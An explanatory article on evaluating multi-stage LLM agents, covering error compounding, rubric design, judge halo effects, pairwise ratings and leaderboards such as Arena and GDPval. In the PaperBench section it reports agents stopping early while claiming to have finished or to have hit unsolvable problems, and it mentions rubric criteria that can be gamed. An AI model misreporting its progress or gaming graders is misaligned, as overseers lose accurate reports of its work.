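*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) uses a coin toss to show why independence between steps matters. Suppose two steps each succeed half the time, depending on the same toss. The run succeeds half the time if both steps succeed on heads, but never if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails. Multiplying the two rates gives a quarter in either case. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) likewise expects results to be better than the product when mistakes cluster on the same hard cases, and worse when handovers between agents introduce new mistakes.

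Wan and colleagues tested the assumption. They multiplied the success rates on the separate parts to predict that models would pass 41.4% of runs on tasks with 20 linked parts. The models passed 74.4%, after the researchers excluded tasks from two families that contained most of the cases no model could pass. Part of the gap comes from the grading, because the long tasks did not require every earlier part to be correct. Wan and colleagues also suggest that models that do well on the early parts of a task tend to do well on the later ones.

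The method of paired tasks can still work when clustering is moderate. Suppose every stage always succeeds on half the bus questions, while the success rates on the other half are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The averages are still 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The paired tasks would give estimates of 0.74, 0.83 and 0.89, which are slightly off but in the right order.

Unequal difficulty between tasks is a more serious problem. Suppose sources with ready-made tables are easier to find, so the success rate for finding is 0.9 in the task that uses them and 0.7 in the others. The same formulas then give 0.79 for finding, 0.71 for extracting and 1.02 for writing. A rate above 1 is impossible, so the evaluator would notice that something was wrong, but a smaller mismatch could make extracting look like the weakest stage without producing an impossible figure. The evaluator can check the estimates against the full task.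 Here they imply a success rate of 0.57, whereas the actual rate is 0.504. A match would be evidence that the estimates are right, but not proof, because errors can cancel out. For tasks with two linked parts, Wan and colleagues' prediction was almost exactly right overall but far off for individual groups of tasks.

Agents also recover from errors. Bu, Peng and colleagues planted a wrong result in the first of four stages of a system for solving maths problems (*Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, 2026). Without any recovery, accuracy would have dropped to zero. Across four models, the system kept 23% to 67% of its normal accuracy, and 69% to 96% when the later stages could see the original problem.

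Recovery changes what an estimated rate means. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) gives a formula for a step followed by an imperfect check:

effective rate = p × (1 − f × b) + (1 − p) × c × r

Here p is the step's own success rate. The check catches a share c of the errors and repairs a share r of those it catches. It also wrongly flags a share f of the correct results and spoils a share b of those it flags. If the agent finds good sources 70% of the time, and c = 0.6, r = 0.7, f = 0.1 and b = 0.2, the effective rate is 0.81. An evaluator who reads 0.81 as the quality of the search overestimates it, because the check raised the rate from 0.70.

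Errors can also make further errors more likely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a GPT-4 coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Harder tasks may explain part of the difference. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found better evidence of a causal effect on a simple repetitive task, where models performed better when the researchers hid older turns and the mistakes in them. As Serval (2026) notes in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, the effect disappeared when models reasoned before answering, so it may depend on the kind of model.

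### Learning from outcomes

A theoretical result seems to point the other way. In reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards, and developers can reward each step or only the whole run. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, learning from whole-run rewards is not far harder, contrary to what many researchers had assumed. The amount of data needed to find a good policy (a rule for choosing actions) grows only polynomially with the length of the run. In the paper's bound, doubling the length requires at most about eight times as many runs, all else being equal, whereas exponential growth would multiply the requirement with every added step.

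Jia and colleagues' method fits a function that assigns a reward to each step, so that the step rewards in each recorded run add up to its known total. Errors could cancel out if the function gives too much credit for searching and too little for writing. The proof limits this risk by relying on many runs that pass through the same intermediate state but have different beginnings and endings. If the totals are right across these combinations, the errors can't vary much between beginnings or between endings. Varied bus tasks help an evaluator for much the same reason. Jia and colleagues also extend the result to preference judgements that follow the Bradley–Terry model.

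The fitted function can still contain a constant error. Suppose it gives every search 0.1 too much and every write-up 0.1 too little, and each run contains one of each. The errors cancel, so every total is correct and the function still ranks policies correctly. This error doesn't harm a developer who uses the function for training, but it may mislead an evaluator who uses it to decide whether search or writing is weaker. The theorem is about choosing good policies, which doesn't require knowing the true reward for each step.

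The conditions are also demanding. The learner needs the full traces as well as the scores, rewards must add up across steps, and each state must contain everything relevant to what follows. The recorded runs must cover the situations a new policy would reach. For language models, the state is often all the text so far. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that covering every state then means covering every complete run, which can require exponentially more data. Their result does not cover Emadi's model for a related reason.

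In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, a follow-up about systems that gather their own data, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) again found that whole-run rewards can be enough if a similar coverage condition holds. But they also constructed a two-step problem in which learning from whole-run rewards takes exponentially more runs than learning from step rewards as the number of unknown quantities in the reward grows. An evaluator can still search a large, varied archive of traces with overall scores for steps that tend to precede bad results, but confirming that those steps are at fault takes some direct evidence about the stages, such as a sample of stage labels or runs restarted from a correct input.

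## Writing a rubric

An evaluator can also try to separate the stages within the score by writing criteria for each one. How well this works depends on how the evaluator builds the rubric and what the grader sees.

### From a request to checkable criteria

A request rarely states everything that matters, so writing a rubric starts with asking the person who will use the output what they need. The transport office may want a figure for next year's budget, or it may want to know why some cities regretted switching to electric buses. *ARCANE* (Masters, Grześkiewicz and Albrecht, 2026) automates this step with a system that asks the client a few clarifying questions before work begins, then turns the answers into weighted criteria, each checked by a rule or a model. Every question counts against the system, because clients have limited patience.

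Other requirements are implied by the task but not stated. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a walking tour for elderly people, which needs rest breaks and accessible routes. Its annotators wrote criteria from the instruction alone, before seeing any responses, so that no single answer would shape the standard. Two annotators worked independently on each task, and a senior reviewer kept only the criteria that both annotators agreed on.

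The author then chooses between holistic levels and separate criteria. Levels are quicker to write, and they let an expert consider how qualities interact, as when thin sourcing makes a confident conclusion worse. They suit decisions such as whether to accept a report. Separate criteria are better when a model does the grading or a developer needs to know what to fix. An author can also collect both an overall rating and criterion scores. If a report's criterion scores add up to a high total but experts rate it poorly overall, the list of criteria is probably missing one, which was Wiseman's complaint about analytic marking.

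Each criterion has to be checkable. *GIM* (2026) and *Beyond Fluency* (2026), two recent benchmarks, require every criterion to test exactly one thing. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) adds that a criterion should contain the information needed to grade it. For example, "mentions that the capital of Canada is Ottawa" is better than "mentions the capital city of Canada", which relies on the grader's knowledge. For the bus report, "uses reliable sources and compares costs fairly" combines two requirements and leaves both vague. Better criteria would be "cites an operator's accounts or an official audit for at least three cities" and "states every cost in euros per kilometre".

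### HealthBench: weights and penalties

HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of medical conversations, uses a flat list of weighted criteria. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark of the same kind, 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Most criteria apply to a single conversation, but 34 "consensus" criteria recur across many, as *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) explains. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and a judge decides whether the reply meets it. The score for one conversation is

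score = points for all criteria met ÷ sum of the positive points available

A negative criterion describes a fault, so a reply that meets it loses points. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reproduces three criteria for replies to a user whose neck hurts from leaning over a phone. A reply earns 9 points for direct instruction on relieving the strain and improving posture, and 6 for suggesting less texting and more calls. It loses 5 for not advising the user to seek professional help if symptoms such as numbness develop. If these were the whole rubric, a reply with only the posture advice would score (9 − 5) ÷ 15, or 27%. Adding the advice about professional help would raise the score to 60%. A reply with none of the three would score −33%.

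Small choices in this arithmetic change the score. The pseudocode in *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) raises negative scores to zero, whereas *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) lets a single conversation score below zero. If one reply scores 60% and another −33%, the average is 30% under the first rule and 13% under the second. The penalty in the neck example is also awkward to grade, because the judge has to mark it "met" when the warning is missing. An author could reward the warning with 5 points instead, but that would raise the score of the reply with only posture advice from 27% to 45%.

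*GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench because the physicians gave no transparent reason for weighting one criterion above another. Adding up points also lets many small merits make up for a serious failure. *ClinConsensus* gives no credit to a reply that meets fewer than 10 of its 30 criteria. That rule penalises thin answers, but a reply that meets 25 criteria and contains one dangerous instruction would still score well. To prevent this, an author can add a gate, a criterion whose failure caps or cancels the score.

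Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, checked the weights in 60 expert-written rubrics for workplace and command-line tasks. A panel of five voted on whether each criterion was essential, and the votes gave a content validity ratio:

ratio = (votes for essential − half the panel) ÷ half the panel

Four votes out of five give a ratio of 0.6, and a unanimous vote gives 1. In 10 of the 48 rubrics where the ratios varied enough to compare, larger weights tended to go to less essential criteria. On average across all 60 rubrics, a response that failed only the most lightly weighted essential criterion would keep 95% of the score. GPT-5.5 simulated the panel's expert personas, so some of these problems may come from the panel's judgements rather than the rubrics. The vote takes little effort, and an author can hold it with real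 colleagues.

In a flat list, a topic's weight also depends on how many criteria cover it. Five one-point criteria about citations make citations worth five points, even if reports nearly always pass or fail them together. Shen and colleagues give less weight to criteria whose scores are correlated. Under their formula, if two criteria have a correlation of 0.8 and a third is independent of both, each of the first two gets about three quarters of the third's weight (assuming all three have equal variance). With GPT-4o as the judge, their weighting raised accuracy at choosing the better of two answers from 70.0% with equal weights to 73.3%.

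### PaperBench: a tree with three kinds of evidence

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe et al., 2025) asks agents to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Each rubric is a tree. The top node is the requirement that the agent reproduce the paper's core contributions, and the branches divide this into narrower requirements until an expert could check each one in under 15 minutes. These final requirements are called leaves, and the rubrics contain 8,316 in total. The judge marks each leaf as pass or fail, and the score of every other node is the weighted average of the scores directly below it.

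A leaf's share of the total is therefore the product of the shares along its path. If one contribution has a weight of 3 out of 5 and a leaf directly below it has a weight of 1 out of 4, the leaf is worth 3/5 × 1/4, or 15% of the score. Splitting that leaf into ten would not increase the contribution's share, which avoids the problem with flat lists.

The leaves are of three kinds. For the 3,674 code development leaves, the judge reads the source code to see whether the agent appears to have implemented something correctly. The 4,076 execution leaves concern whether the code ran, and the 566 result match leaves concern whether the output agrees with the paper's findings. After the agent finishes, the evaluators run its script on a fresh machine and save the log and output files. The judge sees the log when grading execution, and both the log and the outputs, but not the source code, when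 grading results. A submission can therefore pass the code development leaf for an experiment but fail the execution leaf because the experiment never ran.

The distinction makes a large difference to the scores. OpenAI's o1 scored 43.4% on a cheaper version of the benchmark that grades only the code, and 24.4% on the full one. Starace and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.48) between o1's results on the two versions. These figures are from April 2025 and don't indicate how current agents would perform.

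Even this rubric showed which work was missing but not why. An agent that gave up after an hour could miss the same leaves of the tree as one that tried and failed. By reading the logs, the researchers learned that most of the models often stopped early, claiming that they had finished or had met a problem they could not solve. When the researchers removed the option to stop and prompted the agent to work piece by piece, o1's score rose from 13.2% to 24.4%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 21.0% to 16.1%.

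Each of these rubrics took tens of hours to write, on average. Two research engineers drafted it and then revised it with an author of the original paper. Starace and colleagues expect that rubrics will not need to be divided as finely when judges are more reliable.

### Two reports that both score 70%

An evaluator can apply the same idea to the bus report on a smaller scale, by grouping the criteria by stage and reporting the subtotals. Suppose two reports get these points:

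| Stage | Points available | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding sources | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| Extracting facts | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Writing up | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 70 | 70 |

Report A is clear and accurate, but it covers only two cities and relies on a manufacturer's brochure. Report B draws on audited accounts from eight cities but never says whether electric buses were cheaper. Their totals are equal, but judging by the subtotals, A's developer should work on search and B's on writing. Reporting subtotals takes almost no extra work because the grader makes no extra judgements.

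The subtotals can still mislead the evaluator about which stage failed, as can any score based only on the finished text. If the agent behind report A found audited accounts for eight cities but lost them when it condensed its notes, it would still get only 10 out of 40 for sources. To notice this, the evaluator would need evidence from earlier in the run, such as the list of pages the agent saved or its table of extracted costs. PaperBench has such evidence because it requires a script and keeps the log.

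Because the stages depend on each other, a failure in one can also distort the score for another. If the facts group included "gives running costs for five cities", report A would lose points for extraction because of a failure in search. "Every cost in the report matches the cited source" is fairer, but report A passes it partly because it contains so few costs. The evaluator should therefore report how many costs the grader checked as well as how many were right. PaperBench's rubric lists requirements in rough order of dependence but doesn't specify which ones a given leaf relies on, and the paper suggests adding that information. Chen and colleagues cite similar work on flat lists, where ignoring these dependencies gives credit that a failed prerequisite should have cancelled.

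### Piloting, and the faults it can find

Before using a rubric, its author should have two people independently grade a few outputs that clearly differ in quality. Criteria on which the graders disagree probably need rewording. Criteria that every output passes don't help compare systems, though an essential safety requirement may be worth keeping. After revising the rubric, the author should regrade the same outputs, because scores from different versions are not comparable.

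Rubrics written by experts need this too. In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) examined HealthBench Professional, a newer benchmark with 525 conversations and 1,135 criteria written by physicians. They used GPT-5.4 to look for eight kinds of fault from RIFT, a taxonomy developed at Snorkel AI, and compared its findings with a majority vote of five models.

| Fault | Meaning | How often models reported it |
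|---|---|---|
| Misaligned or rigid | Grades the wrong aim, or demands something needlessly narrow | 65.4% of criteria (majority vote: 55.9%) |
| Subjective | Uses evaluative words without an anchor | 40.7% of criteria (majority vote: 16.4%) |
| Non-atomic | Bundles several requirements into one | 29.6% of criteria (majority vote: 11.3%) |
| Ungrounded | Requires a factual check without supplying the facts or a procedure | 23.3% of criteria (majority vote: 20.6%) |
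| Missing criteria | Omits something the request implies | 97.7% of conversations (majority vote: 89.1%) |
| Low signal | Gives similar scores to responses of different quality | 89.7% of conversations (as low as 12.4% with another model) |
| Hackable | Lets a response score well without being better | 1.6% to 41.9% of conversations, depending on the model |
| Redundant | Counts the same requirement more than once | 8.8% of conversations in MentalHealthBench, a related benchmark |

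These figures are rough, because the models agreed little on which criteria were faulty. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 means no better than chance and 1 is perfect), averaged only 0.08 to 0.30 depending on the fault, compared with 0.74 to 0.88 when the same models judged whether a reply met a criterion. Models may also be too ready to find fault. When Aich and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.8 a mix of sound and deliberately damaged rubrics, it recognised only 18% of the sound ones as sound. Their newer version of the taxonomy adds a ninth fault, badly set weights, which is hard to detect from the wording of the criteria.

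Dixit and Hosseini tested whether bundling, one of the faults, changes scores. They split each bundled criterion worth P points into N criteria worth P/N each, then had the same judge regrade the same replies. Splitting should raise scores when a criterion requires "all of the following", because a partial answer earned nothing before the split, and lower them when it requires "at least one of the following", because a single item earned full marks. Among conversations with a bundle of the relevant kind, scores rose by 18.9 points in the first case and fell by 8.2 to 15.9 points in the second.

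Splitting every bundle had a small effect on the whole benchmark because most conversations had none. It lowered the scores of six models by 0.6 to 2.9 points and left their ranking unchanged. On MentalHealthBench, where more than half of the "at least one" bundles are penalties, most scores went up. Splitting a criterion can also make the rubric worse, since a physician may mean that any one of three warnings is enough. An author who only wants to rank models can probably tolerate some bundling, but it matters more when the score has to clear a fixed threshold.

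### Rubrics written by models

Writing rubrics takes so long that many evaluators have a model do it. Zhang and colleagues measured how much this reduces accuracy, using 1,147 pairs of responses with known human preferences. Judges chose the better response with no rubric, with a rubric they had generated themselves, or with one written by people.

| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
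|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |

The best judges reached about 85% accuracy with human rubrics but only the high fifties with rubrics they wrote themselves (guessing would give 50%). Generating more criteria made little difference, but giving Gemini 3 Flash just two items from the human rubric raised its accuracy to 75.4%. The five generation methods tested recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and the most successful one started from broad criteria chosen by people.

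A plausible rubric can reverse a verdict. In one case, a user asked, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", without giving an interest rate. The human-written rubric rewarded a response that pointed out the missing rate and asked for it. The generated rubric checked the arithmetic, so the judge preferred a response that had assumed 3%.

The gap is probably smaller on ordinary tasks, because Zhang and colleagues selected difficult pairs. In many, the worse response was longer or better formatted, and in others, judge models had reasoned badly. Newer judge models have also come out since, and a generated criterion may be sensible even if it matches nothing in the human rubric.

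Better methods of generating rubrics help. On JudgeBench, a set of hard response pairs, Shen and colleagues found that GPT-4o chose correctly 55.6% of the time without a rubric and only 42.9% with one generated from the question alone. When the generator was also given eight sample responses, accuracy rose to 66.8%. Their full method reached 73.3%. It splits any criterion that more than two of the eight responses satisfy, removes duplicates, and discards criteria that favour a weaker model's responses over a stronger one's. The last step could remove good criteria when the weaker model is more cautious or concise.

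Sample responses help a model write a rubric, apparently because it needs examples to see where answers differ. Zhang and colleagues hid them from their annotators, who could already infer what the task required. A reasonable compromise is to have a person list the essential requirements first, let a model propose additions after reading sample outputs, and have the person remove whatever the client wouldn't care about.

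### The halo effect

Even well-written criteria may not produce independent scores. In the halo effect, which psychologists described in human raters in 1920, a grader's overall impression influences the scores for individual qualities. A judge that scores report A's prose highly may also give its sources higher scores than they deserve. The subtotals for the three stages would then rise and fall together, and the evaluator would mistake the judge's overall impression for separate evidence about each stage.

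*Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) analysed 12,000 judgements by GPT-4o and found that its scores for correctness, completeness and style largely followed a single underlying factor. This correlation alone doesn't prove a halo effect, because a model that gets its facts right may also write well. A test for a halo effect has to remove the correlation that real differences in quality would produce.

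In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) tested for a halo effect in the scores that 12 models gave 977 Brazilian student essays on five competencies. Sunkavalli used a statistical model to predict each score from the essay's quality, the judge's severity and the competency's difficulty, then measured whether the remaining errors were correlated across competencies. With no halo, the correlation should be near zero, but it averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across judges. Trained human raters show the effect too. On two sets of English essays that people and models scored with the same criteria, no model had a stronger halo than the more affected of the two human raters. Sunkavalli regards this comparison as unresolved because the estimates depend heavily on how the statistical model is fitted.

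Asking for each score in a separate call roughly halved the halo, from a median of 0.31 to 0.16 among six cheaper judges. An evaluator can run a simpler version of this test by grading the same outputs both ways and counting the verdicts that change. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) made this comparison on HealthBench and also tried reordering the criteria, removing some and adding irrelevant ones. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, 88.7% of verdicts were the same whether it saw one criterion or the whole list. All verdicts matched in only 36% of conversations, but each conversation had up to ten criteria, so even scattered changes would produce a figure close to that. Repeating the same call changed at most 2% of verdicts, so random variation explains little of the difference.

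Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared language models with cheaper classifiers as graders and reached the same main findings whether the language models saw each criterion in a separate call or the whole rubric at once. They also note that separate calls for n criteria cost much less than n times as much as a single call. If the rubric is grouped by stage, one call per stage is cheaper still, with the judge seeing only the evidence for that stage. A judge that grades the bus report's source list without seeing the prose can't be influenced by how well the report is written.

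## Comparing outputs in pairs

An evaluator who can't say in advance what makes a good bus report can skip the criteria and ask graders which of two reports is better. The evaluator then has to turn the verdicts into a ranking, and the usual method relies on assumptions that often fail for open-ended work.

### Collecting the verdicts

Graders shouldn't know which system wrote which report, because they may favour a name they trust. Removing the names is not always enough. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) had professionals compare work by people and by models, with the models' names removed from the files but the style unchanged. Some graders may have guessed the source, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude frequently wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok.

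The evaluator should also randomise which report comes first or show each pair in both orders. This matters especially for model judges, which can favour one position. If a judge picks the first report in both orders, the evaluator can record a tie.

Graders also need instructions for awkward cases, such as broken files. Without a rule, one grader might prefer a well-written report whose cost table won't open, and another might reject it at once. *WorkFactory* (2026), a paper on training agents for office work, includes a judge prompt that treats missing, empty or corrupt files as substantive failures. The judge must return a winner or a tie, a short explanation and up to ten comparisons that decided the result.

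Papers commonly count ties in one of two ways. Suppose graders compare reports from systems A and B 100 times, and A wins 60, B wins 20 and 20 are ties. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) counts each tie as half a win for each side, which would give A 70%. Patwardhan and colleagues report the share of wins and ties together, which would give A 80%. Published win rates are comparable only if the papers count ties in the same way.

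### From verdicts to a rating

The Bradley–Terry model gives each system a strength, written θ, and predicts how often one will beat another:

P(A beats B) = e^θA ÷ (e^θA + e^θB)

It resembles Thurstone's law but uses a logistic curve instead of a normal one. If A wins a share p of its comparisons with B, the gap between them is

θA − θB = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

The right-hand side is the log-odds of a win. If A wins 75% of the time, its odds are 3 to 1 and the gap is ln 3, or about 1.10. Many leaderboards multiply the gap by 400 ÷ ln 10, or about 173.7, to convert it to the Elo scale, which comes from chess. On that scale, a 75% win rate is a lead of about 191 points.

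The model can also predict the result of a pairing that nobody has run. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1 in each pairing. These odds multiply, so A should beat C at odds of 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. With more than two systems, a program finds the strengths that make all the observed verdicts most probable.

The original Elo procedure instead updates the ratings after every comparison:

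new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

In Elo, the result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and K sets how much a single result can change a rating. With K at 32, a system that is 191 points ahead gains 8 points if it wins and drops 24 if it loses. Elo's final ratings depend on the order of the comparisons, which makes little sense for models that don't change between votes. *Ranking Unraveled* (2024) tested Elo and Bradley–Terry on Chatbot Arena votes, using sets of three models in which the first beat the second and the second beat the third. Bradley–Terry kept that order in 77% of the sets and Elo in 68%.

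Ratings from small studies are imprecise. After 100 comparisons between two evenly matched systems, the 95% margin of error on the gap between their Elo ratings is about ±68 points. Halving that margin requires 400 comparisons in total.

### Equal ratings and circular preferences

An agent that is weak at sourcing and one that is weak at writing, like those behind the two reports that both scored 70%, can also tie in pairwise comparisons. If half the graders care mainly about sourcing and half about readability, each agent wins 50% of the comparisons and they get the same rating, as two copies of a single agent would.

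Graders will probably call two nearly identical reports a tie more often than two reports with opposite faults, so the number of ties can help distinguish these cases. Evaluators should publish wins, ties and losses separately, because counting ties as half-wins hides how many there were.

Preferences can also run in a circle. Suppose three bus reports rank as follows:

| Quality | Best | Middle | Worst |
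|---|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | A | B | C |
| Accuracy | B | C | A |
| Readability | C | A | B |

A grader who chooses whichever report is better on two of the three qualities will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If graders compare each pair equally often, Bradley–Terry gives all three reports the same strength and so predicts an even split for every pair, even if the graders were unanimous each time. According to *ELSPR* (2025), model judges are prone to circular preferences when outputs are good in different ways, as here, or when the differences are too small to notice reliably.

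When preferences form a cycle, Elo ratings depend on how often each pair is compared. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 75% of the time. If each pair is compared equally often, all three get the same rating. If 80% of the comparisons are between A and B and 10% are in each of the other pairings, A is rated about 150 Elo points above B, with C halfway between them. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) proves that Elo ratings in general depend on the mix of pairings when the gap between two systems isn't the sum of their gaps through a third.

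The gaps can fail to add up even when the preferences don't form a circle. In an example from *The Network HHD* (2020), A beats B 99% of the time and B beats C 99% of the time, but A beats C only 51% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each pairing gives the correct order, A, B, C, but predicts win rates of 68%, 68% and 82% for the same three pairs. An evaluator can detect this by comparing the predicted and observed win rates for each pair.

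That check requires results from many pairings, but low-budget studies often compare every system with a single baseline. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) ranked 20 models both ways and measured how closely each ranking matched Chatbot Arena's. Comparing every model with every other raised the rank correlation from 0.81 to 0.85. Correcting for answer length raised it much further, to 0.95, even with a single baseline.

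### Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, uses the Bradley–Terry model to turn its visitors' votes into scores, as Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* explains. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's weekly summary, gives the general text ranking for 16–22 November 2026. These are some of the top ten:

| Rank | Model | Score | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 1527 ± 10 | 4,262 |
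| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 1520 ± 5 | 27,193 |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 1513 ± 9 | 5,555 |
| 4 | Muse Wonder (Meta) | 1511 ± 6 | 16,158 |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 1506 ± 6 | 18,286 |
| 7 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 1503 ± 9 | 5,216 |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 1501 ± 4 | 64,074 |

The differences are small. Carbon's 7-point lead over Argon implies that it would win about 51% of their comparisons, and the first-place model's 26-point lead over the tenth implies a win rate of about 54%. Arena also publishes a rank spread, the range of places a model could hold given the margins of error. In Arena's table from about a week earlier, the ninth-place model could have ranked anywhere from 4th to 20th.

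The order also changes with the task. Fable 5.2 was seventh for general text but first on Arena's separate rankings for front-end programming and for agents. Its programming score fell by 14 points in a week, which is within its 16-point margin of error. New votes and new competitors can also change a score when the model hasn't changed.

Voters may reward long or attractively formatted answers. LMSYS (2024), the group that started Arena, therefore introduced "style control", which adjusts the ranking for an answer's length and its use of headings, bold text and lists. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) describes the method, which adds style terms to the Bradley–Terry model:

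log-odds that A wins = θA − θB + γ × (length of A − length of B) ÷ (length of A + length of B) + similar terms for formatting

The program estimates γ, the effect of length, from the votes. Suppose γ is 0.8 and A's report has 1,500 words while B's has 500. The length term is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so A would win about 60% of the time even if the systems were equally strong. In that paper's analysis, length had a larger effect than any of the formatting features.

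Style control can overcorrect, because a longer report may also cover more cities or explain its figures better. The effect of formatting is also hard to separate from that of other factors, such as length. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analysed votes from Compar:IA, a French site similar to Arena. Bold text was associated with 20.4% higher odds of winning when the statistical model included only formatting, but 11.0% higher odds when it also included length and language. Adjusting for formatting made the ranking agree slightly more with Arena's but less with capability benchmarks. Neither result was decisive, so evaluators should look at rankings with and without the adjustment.

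*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticised how Arena collected its votes. Some companies, notably Meta, Google, OpenAI and Amazon, tested many private versions of their models, and Arena did not require them to publish every version. If a company tests ten equally good versions, each with a 95% margin of error of ±10 points, the highest score will be about 8 points too high on average, by luck. If those votes carry over to the public ranking, this advantage is larger than the current gap between first and second place.

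The paper also found that Arena showed some companies' models to voters more often than others. If preferences followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, uneven sampling would make some scores more precise without favouring any model. When preferences are circular, uneven sampling can also change the scores themselves. Companies whose models appear more often also get more data on what voters like, which they can use in training.

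In December 2024, Arena committed to a consistent sampling rate, but the paper reports that disparities continued. Vote totals were still growing unevenly in November 2026, when Gemini 4 Argon gained about 6,400 votes between the two weekly tables and Gemini 4 Carbon gained none. Google makes both models, so the difference is not evidence that Arena favours one company, and the tables don't explain it.

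A broader objection is that visitors' votes measure how persuasive an answer is to typical users asking typical questions. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) contrasts this with performance on long tasks with real consequences. Arena's agent ranking partly addresses this by also reporting how often models complete tasks and how often they hallucinate when using tools. The general text ranking is much weaker evidence of whether an agent could research a bus report.

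### GDPval

OpenAI's GDPval uses pairwise comparison to evaluate models on professional work. Patwardhan and colleagues had experts with an average of 14 years' experience write 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average and require products such as spreadsheets, slide decks and design files. For a public subset of 220 tasks, experts in the relevant occupation compared the models' work with a human professional's, without being told which was which.

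Each comparison took over an hour on average. For each model, the researchers collected nine comparisons per task, which comes to 1,980 comparisons and about 2,000 hours of expert time. Even so, experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time.

In 2025, the best model was Claude Opus 4.1, whose work won or tied in 47.6% of comparisons. By April 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), the figures were 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Every comparison is with a professional's work, so these figures give some indication of absolute quality, unlike an Arena score. But a model's report can beat a poor human one, so we can't conclude that 84.9% of GPT-5.5's work was fit to use.

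Epoch AI has described GDPval as the closest to saturation of three benchmarks of economically valuable work, meaning that scores have little room to rise. It also considers the tasks less realistic because they are self-contained, with no messy environment for the agent to navigate. One way around saturation is to compare models with each other. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, publishes Elo ratings for its own version of the benchmark, GDPval-AA v2. In September 2026, it rated GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which implies that Astra would win about 44% of their comparisons. Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with Sol's 45. It may have stopped too soon, but we can't tell from the rating.

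In GDPval, the experts' written reasons gave the most useful evidence about particular failures. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout, and GPT-5 on accuracy. Patwardhan and colleagues grouped the reasons experts gave for rejecting a model's work. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, while Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they failed to follow instructions.

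The researchers then told GPT-5 to check its work more carefully, including by viewing its files as images. The share of agents that viewed their files this way rose from 15% to 97%. The black squares that had appeared in more than half of GPT-5's PDFs disappeared, and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. Unlike a list of wins and losses, the written reasons described the fault in the finished files, and the record of the agents' actions suggested where it arose, because most agents had never looked at the pages they produced.

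### JudgmentBench: pairs against rubrics

The most direct comparison of pairwise judgements and rubrics is JudgmentBench, in which Yang and colleagues had 51 lawyers use both methods. The lawyers had 3 to 35 years' experience, with a median of 10. The 30 tasks came from a private collection of legal work and ranged from revising an indemnification clause to preparing questions for jurors.

The researchers used prompts to set an order of quality that didn't depend on either method. They told Claude Opus 4.6 to write at an "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" level on six qualities, including completeness, precision and nuance, and had it produce 50 versions at each level for every task. For each task, a lawyer saw one version from each level and either scored all three with an expert-written rubric or compared them in all three possible pairs. The lawyers alternated between the methods from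 task to task, which produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences.

| Measure | Pairs | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Individual judgements that favoured the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

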